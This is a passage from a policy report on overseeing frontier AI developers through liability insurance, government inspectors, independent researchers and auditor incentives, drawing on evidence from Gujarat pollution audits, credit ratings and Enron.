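Weil replies that insurers don't need a precise probability, only a price at which they are willing to offer cover. They covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss history, and for AI they could consider training compute, test results and how widely a developer deploys its models. This answers the objection that nobody could set a premium, but an insurer still wouldn't know how large a discount to give for the $10 million measure. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement about which AI safeguards work best. An insurer could hire independent evaluators to find out, but they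 would rely on the same immature science as any other auditor.

AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests that the American government ask insurers to estimate their losses in imagined AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism. Insurers would probably learn more about the size of possible losses than about which precautions prevent them. Even crude prices could help, however. As Trout observes, a premium based only on the scale of a developer's operations would make rapid expansion more expensive.

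### Competition between insurers

A developer could shop for a lenient insurer just as it could shop for a lenient verifier. Weil answers that a lenient insurer loses money when claims arrive, which is convincing for frequent accidents but less so for rare ones. An insurer that charged half the right price for a 2% annual risk would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim, so its managers could collect their bonuses and leave before the losses appeared.

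Trout accepts that insurers competing hard for customers may underprice cover and neglect prevention, especially in a new market where they also want data. He also raises a problem identified by the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers make good regulators. If one insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium without sharing the cost. Cyber insurers also still use questionnaires partly because a more intrusive assessment might drive clients away.

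An insurer can also reduce its claims without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers cyber insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use it. Strict liability would make avoiding such records less useful, since victims would not need to prove carelessness, but lawyers could still dispute what caused the harm.

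Trout's remedy is to limit competition. He would require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, only against catastrophes, with coverage of at least about $2 billion each. Policies could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Developers could not use captives, which are insurance companies they own themselves. He would prefer a single mutual insurer owned jointly by all the covered developers, with a compulsory pool of ordinary insurers as the fallback.

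A mutual insurer could draw on the developers' expertise, and each member would have a reason to worry about the others' accidents. But the companies would also control the insurer that examines them. Trout acknowledges that where victims must prove negligence, a monopoly insurer may prefer low industry standards, because they make negligence harder to prove.

### Who pays above the limit

The $4 billion policy in the example probably isn't available today. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to stop offering it somewhere past $500 million. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues cover in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

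Less cover might still be enough in the example. A $500 million policy on top of the developer's own $800 million would put $1.3 billion at stake, so the measure would save up to $13 million. The developer would pay for the measure if the premium reflected more than two fifths of the risk reduction. But at Trout's rates, the policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year against expected claims of $10 million. Weil thinks the system is working if a developer slows down because it can't afford its premium. However, a premium several times the expected claims could also stop projects that are worth their risks.

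Private insurers also would not cover the first commercial nuclear reactors until the government intervened, and the Price–Anderson Act of 1957 led to insurance pools. Plant operators became the only parties liable for an accident, up to a limit. If damages exceed the private insurance, the operators of all licensed reactors must contribute. The precedent shows that insurers can cover a catastrophe they have never seen. It is weaker evidence that insurance alone makes an industry safe, because federal regulators also license and inspect reactors.

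Weil suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Five developers with $800 million each could together pay for the $4 billion accident, and each would have a financial interest in how careful the others were. They would need some way to inspect one another in order to act on that interest.

No pool of private money could pay for the worst disasters. The LawAI essay notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and concedes that an insurer facing losses on that scale has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Suppose another safety measure costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in ten thousand. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but a developer with $20 billion of insurance would save only $2 million in premiums.

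Weil argues that tighter security and closer monitoring prevent both insurable accidents and catastrophes, so pressure from insurers would help with both. That is probably true of many precautions, but not of those that matter only in extreme cases. He wants courts to encourage these by awarding punitive damages after near misses. If there were a hundred near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, damages of $10 billion per near miss would have the same expected cost as paying for the catastrophe. But a court would have to estimate that ratio, and even $10 billion would bankrupt a smaller developer.

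Other proposals would raise more money in advance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) favours catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging developers fees based on their risk. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method meant to reward honest answers. The fees could give developers an incentive to improve safety even if the government could never fully compensate victims, but only if the estimates were accurate enough to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

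### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Most ordinary business policies say nothing about AI, and in 2025 brokers generally expected them to cover the AI losses seen so far. Insurers have since begun to exclude these losses. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a standard exclusion for general liability insurance from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording and is not the international standards body also called ISO. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no replacement cover from insurers in the state-regulated "admitted" market. By November, the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability insurance, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

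Specialist cover for AI is growing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London now cover losses from chatbot errors. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products with 55 threats and finds that insurers are developing separate products for separate kinds of loss. It describes the most novel problem as the dependence of many businesses on the same few models, because one failure could lead all those businesses to claim at once.

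The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A business that loses its cover may demand a safer product or a guarantee from the developer, but its insurer has excluded the risk without inspecting anything. Pressure from these customers does not help strangers harmed by a model the developer has not released.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, comes closer to the arrangement supporters of insurance want. It launched in July 2025 with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and liability insurance. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that the audit results determine the cost and availability of cover. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI agents need independent testing, just as cars are crash-tested by independent bodies and not by Toyota. In February 2026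 the voice-AI company ElevenLabs bought a policy. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes a standard with 50 requirements, pass-or-fail technical tests, and policies that cover the three to five risks a client worries about most.

AIUC wrote the standard, performs the audits and sells the insurance, so it has a commercial interest in all three. Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, and VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents* lists the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the investors. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*). It designs its policies with traditional insurers, and if those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC's incentives are closer to a paid auditor's than Weil's argument assumes.

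ElevenLabs's policy covers risks such as false answers and leaked data, which mainly hurt businesses that buy AI agents and the customers of those businesses. The buyers already have reasons to demand safety. Weil and Trout want compulsory insurance for catastrophes. These mostly threaten outsiders, and few insurers will cover them voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act would not change this, because it requires verification but not insurance. Weil thinks a single amendment could connect the two.

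## Scrutiny by public inspectors and outside researchers whom the developer does not choose

Accountants, licensed verifiers and insurers all earn money from the developers they examine, and under most of the schemes described so far, the developer can replace them. Supporters of the fifth view think this dependence undermines the examination, however good the rules are. They want examiners whom the developer can't choose, pay or dismiss, such as public inspectors, university researchers or journalists.

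Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, ten of which use third parties. In six of those ten, including organic food labels and company accounts, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor. In the other four, including nursing homes and clinical trials, a regulator is in charge and the examiners work for the public. Raji and colleagues conclude that calling an auditor a "third party" guarantees little. If a developer chooses and pays the auditor, decides what she can see and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may work no differently from an internal review.

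The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, counts auditors hired by a company as second parties. It uses "third party" only for examiners who have no contract with the company, such as journalists and independent researchers.

Outsiders also ask different questions from internal reviewers. According to Raji and colleagues, internal reviewers tend to look for problems that worry customers or regulators, because those can cost the company money. A company that sells software to the police naturally listens to the police, although the people the police stop and search may have more to lose from a mistake. This is the externality problem again, since the people harmed do not commission the audit.

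### How a favourable report can weaken pressure for reform

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a German Marshall Fund paper, warns of "audit washing", in which an inadequate audit makes a harmful practice look acceptable. An audit can have this effect even if everything in it is true.

Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired an auditing firm that reviewed the documentation for just one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue handled the publicity and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results. In another of their examples, the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be 100% accurate for every demographic group under a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union. But much of the legal action against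 Clearview concerned how it had collected people's photographs, which an accuracy test doesn't address.

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed the field and catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work. They warn that, because the field had few shared standards, outsiders could hardly verify a company's claim that its product had been audited, and such claims might make harm worse.

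AI Now's main objection would apply even to honest and competent audits. An audit usually measures how well a system works, which can distract from the question of whether anyone should use it at all. AI Now fears that audits are displacing firmer measures, such as bans on certain practices, and notes that the industry has helped to promote audits. That support suggests companies expect audits to burden them less than the alternatives, but it is weak evidence that audits fail, since a careful company might also welcome them.

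A favourable report could be valuable to a developer without making anyone safer. In the running example, the developer comes out $6 million ahead by skipping the $10 million safety measure. Suppose public alarm has created a 50% chance that legislators will require the measure, and a favourable report would cut that chance to 10%. The report would then be worth $2.4 million to the developer (40% of $6 million), at least four times the price of the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

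The audit might also persuade the developer to adopt the measure. Write *a* for the chance of that, *p*₀ for the chance that legislators require the measure if there is no audit, and *p*₁ for the chance that they require it after an audit that changed nothing. The audit makes the measure more likely only if

*a* > (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₁).

With the figures above, *a* has to exceed 44%. But if legislators had a 10% chance of acting and the report halved it, an *a* of a little over 5% would be enough. The dispute between AI Now and the auditors is therefore partly about how likely legislators are to act. People who think strong laws are within reach will see more risk in a reassuring audit than people who think the alternative is no scrutiny at all.

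Auditors and their supporters reply that bad audits are a reason to improve auditing. NTIA acknowledges that standards are in short supply but argues that compulsory independent evaluations would provide a check on false claims and encourage better methods. In *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen consider how AI assurance could become a profession. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes permanent boards to set and update audit standards, partly to prevent "safety washing". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, makes the more modest case that outside assessments can confirm or supplement a company's own work.

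Many critics of audit washing accept much of this reply. Costanza-Chock and colleagues first recommend requiring independent audits against clearly defined standards. They would also make auditors disclose key findings for peer review, involve the people most likely to be harmed, and have the auditors formally evaluated. AI Now is more sceptical, but it contrasts broad audits with narrower inspections by regulators. Australia's competition regulator, for example, examined the ranking algorithm of the travel website Trivago to find out whether it broke a specific law. An inspector who has a clear legal question to answer and can go to court has less room to produce a vague but reassuring report.

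### Government AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the best-known public examiners of frontier models. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't need to please developers to keep operating. They can also employ people with security clearances, who can test, without revealing secrets to the developer, whether a model helps with weapons.

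But both institutes began by testing models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. A developer that can refuse a test, or provide the model only a few days before release, still has some control over its examiner. Although a publicly funded institute doesn't rely on developers for fees, one that depends on such agreements has a reason to avoid embarrassing a company whose next model it hopes to test.

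A law could remove that fear by giving inspectors a right of entry. The Berlin think tank interface wants European governments to build or expand their own testing capacity, citing the British and American institutes and a newer one in France. It also wants them to fund private assessors, because it expects demand to grow. A government can combine the two approaches by testing the riskiest models itself and checking a sample of the private auditors' work on the rest.

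### Four kinds of examination in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority the power to examine the most capable models. It also relies on self-assessment by companies and on outside assessors they choose, and people often confuse these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who examines | Who chooses the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Most uses listed as high-risk, such as software for hiring | The company | The company |
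| Outside conformity assessment | Some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | A "notified body" that a national authority has approved | Usually the company |
| External evaluation under the code of practice | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | An independent evaluator | The developer |
| Evaluation by the AI Office | General-purpose models | European Commission staff or experts they appoint | The AI Office |

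The first two arrangements mostly concern products built for a particular purpose. A company that makes hiring software normally checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. A notified body is like a licensed verifier in that the state approves it but the company usually chooses and pays it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

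The other two arrangements apply to frontier developers. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. It presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to test their own models and to bring in qualified independent evaluators. The two main exceptions to outside evaluation are when the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified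 independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* addresses who should count as qualified and independent. The AI Office has held a workshop on the same question, and interface wants the office to accredit these evaluators.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires developers to assign four separate roles within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Clear roles would help an inspector find the person who approved a risky decision, but they don't replace the inspector, because the company appoints everyone who fills them.

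The AI Office, part of the Commission, comes closest to the inspector that supporters of this view want. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect.

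For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $150 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the office has to detect the violation first, and its power to inspect gives developers little reason to change if they rarely expect an inspection.

### Public expertise and political pressure

Governments have often lacked the staff to use their powers. Raji and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration has struggled to assess medical devices that use AI, and has largely relied on the makers' own tests of limited past data. A 2022 bill in Congress would have added 75 staff to the Federal Trade Commission because the agency had too few people for this kind of oversight. The shortage is worse for frontier AI, because the engineers best able to inspect a developer can usually earn far more by working for one.

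Public examiners can also overlook a problem for years. NIST, the American standards agency, regularly tested facial recognition systems. It had the skill and access to compare their accuracy across demographic groups, but did not think to do so until after outside researchers published the study Gender Shades in 2018. It then found that Asian and African American people could be up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men.

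Regulators in other fields stretch small budgets by inspecting the places people complain about. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. They propose a national system for reporting incidents involving algorithms, so that inspectors would know where to look first. But they also cite evidence that people in poor neighbourhoods complain less about broken streets, so inspectors who rely only on complaints may neglect the people who most need help. Such inspectors would also miss harms whose victims never learn that AI was involved.

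Politicians can also change what a public examiner looks for. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute and made it responsible, among other things, for guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An agency that defends an industry abroad may find it awkward to criticise that industry. Ministers who want their country to lead in AI may also hesitate to let an inspector delay its top AI company.

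This weakens the case for relying on a single public inspector, but it doesn't make private auditors look much better, since they face pressure from their clients. A government and a developer often want different things, so a developer would find it harder to influence both a public inspector and a group of independent researchers than either alone. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) similarly argues that the EU needs audits by researchers and civil society to cover what the AI Act's own checks leave out.

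### Examination without an invitation

Anyone can examine a product that is on sale to the public. A researcher might ask a chatbot thousands of medical questions and count the dangerous answers, or a journalist might submit identical job applications under different names. They don't need the developer's permission to publish, but they can usually see only what an ordinary customer sees.

Companies have often tried to stop this kind of work. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its political advertising, and in 2021 it disabled their accounts. Raji and colleagues report that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. Few researchers can afford to defend a lawsuit, so a large company can discourage them without winning one.

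American researchers have particularly worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986. When companies refuse to share data, researchers often have to collect it automatically from web pages, which many websites forbid in their terms of service. A federal court ruled in 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the act, but a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account.

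Supporters therefore want a "safe harbour", protection for people who test systems in good faith and follow certain rules. A legal safe harbour protects them from lawsuits and prosecution, and a technical one from losing their accounts. Account loss is an important concern in AI because a researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon looks just like someone who wants to make one. Speakers at a workshop reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) broadly agreed that AI evaluators needed both. One of them, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, noted that existing protections cover security tests but do not clearly cover tests for discrimination or harmful answers.

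A safe harbour could also help criminals, who might claim to be researchers when caught. The usual solution is to attach conditions, such as leaving other users' data alone and telling the developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. These conditions are easier to apply to people who register first, but a developer that runs the register can exclude its critics. AI Now raises this concern about European rules that give "vetted" researchers access to data from large online platforms. Journalists and campaigners may not qualify, and a company may object that a request is too burdensome. An independent body could run the register instead of the developer.

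### Reporting flaws

Researchers who find a flaw also need someone to report it to. In ordinary software security, they tell the maker privately, give it time to fix the problem and then publish. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that AI had no such routine. A flaw in one language model may affect hundreds of products built on it, and the researcher may not know whether to tell the model's developer, the companies that use it, or both. People also disagree about whether an AI system's behaviour is a flaw, which happens less often with ordinary software problems such as a password leak.

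Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure as a possible solution. A developer would first publish a fuller description of what its system should and shouldn't do. When someone reported a flaw, automated checks would help confirm it, and an adjudication process would settle disputes. The range of reportable problems would grow as people found new uses for the system. This would strengthen the first step between scrutiny and a changed decision by giving developers fewer excuses for ignoring what outsiders found.

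Developers offer some routes for outside testers. OpenAI described three to the workshop: a network of outside experts who look for new risks, assessments by specialists such as government institutes, and funding for independent research. Companies also pay bounties, as in 2025, when OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that could defeat its safeguards on a set of biology and chemistry questions. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so the programme could improve safety without making OpenAI answerable to the public. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU code go further by promising not to take legal action against independent evaluators who test their models in good faith under its conditions.

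An examiner who can work without official access has more freedom to criticise. In a comment under *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unfortunate for the group but would not threaten its survival. The same loss would threaten the survival of an organisation whose only work is testing unreleased models.

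### Conditions for assessments that protect the public

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology's September 2026 advice on designing outside assessment, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change much.

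CDT also worries about capture and about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from smaller competitors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Most industry proposals concentrate on catastrophes, and CDT fears they will overlook threats to civil rights. Miranda Bogen, CDT's chief technologist, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Someone other than the tester has to be able to stop the release of a model found to be dangerous.

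Bogen also signed an open letter in a personal capacity, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories set five conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer:

- No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator, gives it other significant business, or makes any payment depend on its findings.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can report where they disagree.
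- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish after a time-limited process of redaction.
- The company can't punish them for an unflattering conclusion, and their funding continues if they reach one.
- They see what senior employees doing comparable work can see, and can talk to staff privately.

The fourth condition comes closest to addressing the concerns of people who distrust hired auditors, because it deals with what happens after a bad report. But a developer would still choose which evaluators to admit. The letter describes embedded evaluation as a supplement to wider access for independent researchers.

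Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a more detailed standard that the letter offers as a model. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and it can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited to examine the next model. Stricter rules could close some of these gaps, but they would shrink an already small pool of evaluators.

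Another approach is to take the choice of examiner away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select, and proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Its criticism overlooks the government institutes but describes most current practice. Raji and colleagues likewise favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Developers could still pay through a levy. Auditors could then criticise a developer without losing a client, but developers would have a strong reason to lobby whoever assigned the auditors.

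## Whether auditors report truthfully when the audited company pays them

An auditor who finds a serious fault can report it or keep quiet to please the client. If the client chooses and pays the auditor's firm, and can hire a different one next year, reporting the fault may cost the firm money.

Suppose a firm expects $500,000 in future profit from a developer, and reporting a fault would raise its chance of losing that developer by 60 percentage points. Honesty then costs the firm $300,000 on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of coming to light, exposure would have to cost the firm more than $6 million to make honesty the better choice. In general, honesty pays when

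*d* × *L* > *r* × *V*,

where *V* is the profit the auditor expects from the client's future business, *r* is how much reporting the fault raises the chance of losing it, *d* is the chance that a false report comes to light, and *L* is what exposure would cost the auditor in lost clients, damages or a lost licence.

Many auditors would tell the truth anyway, out of professional pride. Others may unintentionally slant their reports in the company's favor, because people who depend on a client tend to adopt its point of view. How often this happens is an empirical question, and economists have measured it in other industries.

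### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire environmental auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

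When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues began the research for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), regulators, auditors and plants all told them that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

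The researchers worked with the board to test a different system. They enrolled all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
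- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to retake a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the retaken ones earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also retook readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance.

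The new rules cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants that hadn't hired them. The same firms behaved differently when the incentives changed, so a few corrupt firms can't explain the whole result. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors putting 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

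Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mainly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

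How much each of the four parts contributed is unknown, because every plant under the new rules received all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that each would work alone. A higher fee without rechecks would let auditors take the money and change nothing. Rechecks without assignment would leave auditors with a reason to build a reputation for leniency, since plants would still choose their auditors. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had an effect of its own, though something else could have changed at the same time.

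The board took up the main ideas in January 2015. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, the board adopted random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade over a longer period, for example if those doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors paid by the companies they audit face almost the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. The safeguards that AI legislators tend to favour may not be enough to keep them honest, because certification, limits on repeat audits and the threat of losing a licence were all in force in Gujarat while auditors were inventing readings.

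Checking auditors by repeating their measurements is harder for AI safety than for pollution. Pollution has an agreed measure, and a second person can take another reading at the same outlet with the same equipment. If the two readings differ widely and consistently, the auditor has probably done something wrong. AI safety has no such measure. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors define dangerous abilities differently and often don't state what would count as a pass. Small differences in software, or even in when an assessor queries the model, can change a result, and developers sometimes update a model during a test.

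Two honest AI auditors can disagree, so if their pay depended on agreement, as in Gujarat's second year, each would have a reason to guess what the other would say. Rechecks would still catch some kinds of dishonesty, because a second team could find out whether the auditor ran the tests she described, whether a document exists, and whether the training logs match her account. The team would have more trouble showing that she was too generous when she called a safeguard "adequate", and a lenient auditor would probably do that rather than make something up.

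The market for frontier AI audits is also much smaller. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the experiment's first year, and an audit took about three days on site. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI, and a thorough audit takes months. Random assignment would often send a developer a firm with the wrong expertise, so the body assigning auditors would have to match their skills to the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it does in AI.

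The money at stake is also larger. The developer in the running example gains $6 million by skipping its safety measure, so it could pay an auditor several times the price of a basic audit to overlook the omission and still profit.

### Credit ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these judgements, but the agencies later began to charge the borrowers instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds while borrowers paid Moody's and investors paid Standard & Poor's.

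Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared bond ratings by Moody's and S&P from 1971 to 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged borrowers. When S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to Moody's level. The average rise was modest, about a fifth of a rating category, and occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

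Higher ratings are not necessarily less truthful. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that credit rating agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after borrowers started paying them. Bonsall attributes this to the better private information that agencies got through their contracts with borrowers. This is a serious argument for letting developers hire their auditors, because developers control most of the evidence about their systems and might show more of it to a firm they chose. A law that guaranteed auditors access to this evidence could provide the same benefit without having developers pay them.

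Jiang and Bonsall could both be right, since an agency might learn more from a paying client and still favour it in close cases. Evidence of this favouritism comes from loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. On one Disney loan, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but the next step down could have cost up to $225,000 a year. Using such differences, Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost it more. When the cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was about 26% lower. Agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade their potentially more profitable clients. Government settlements with the two main agencies over inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis made no visible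 difference.

The median downgrade in their data would have cost the borrower only $520,000 a year. An AI developer could lose far more by delaying a major release, so it would have a stronger reason to pressure its auditor.

Having investors pay doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research suggesting that rating agencies may also favour what paying investors want to hear, though less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. Similarly, a business that had already built its products on an AI model might prefer an auditor who approved of the model.

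Factory audits show a smaller bias. Many Western brands send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits, conducted by one large firm in 66 countries, and compared audits of the same factory over time. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations (5.9 on average instead of 6.5) when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the brand. The brands nearly always decided who paid, so bad factories were not simply choosing to hire their own auditors. Audit teams also recorded 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, and more violations when their members had better training.

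Short and colleagues had no independent count of the true violations, so they could compare auditors but not measure how many violations all of them missed. The effect of payment still looks much weaker than in Gujarat, possibly because the auditing firm wanted to keep the brands' business as well as the factories'. AI developers often have no similarly powerful customer who reads the full report.

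### Arthur Andersen and the value of a reputation

Defenders of client-paid auditors usually argue that no sensible firm would risk its reputation for one client. The Journal of Accountancy (1998) describes a fraud case in which an American judge relied on this argument. Investors had accused an accounting firm of condoning its client's fraud, but the judge held that ordinary fees were not a sufficient motive. It would have been "economically irrational" for the firm to risk its reputation, its licence and huge damages to protect those fees. In the terms used earlier, the judge assumed that *d* × *L* was much larger than *r* × *V*.

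Arthur Andersen, Enron's accounting firm, had a reputation to lose, but it also earned much more from Enron than its audit fees. Multinational Monitor's *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?* puts Andersen's consulting fees from Enron at $27 million. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), $5.7 million of Andersen's fees came from advice on partnerships whose accounts later became central to the scandal. Enron's own investigation found that Andersen appeared to have failed to meet its professional responsibilities, partly by not telling the board about its concerns over internal controls. At a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the chairman said that more than 4,000 employees had lost their jobs and $70 billion in wealth had vanished.

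Enron shows that concern for reputation doesn't always keep auditors honest, but not that it never does. Scandals reveal the auditors who gave in, while those who stayed honest because they feared a scandal go unnoticed. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, may have failed because the partners who served Enron had the most to lose if Enron left, whereas the whole firm shared its reputation.

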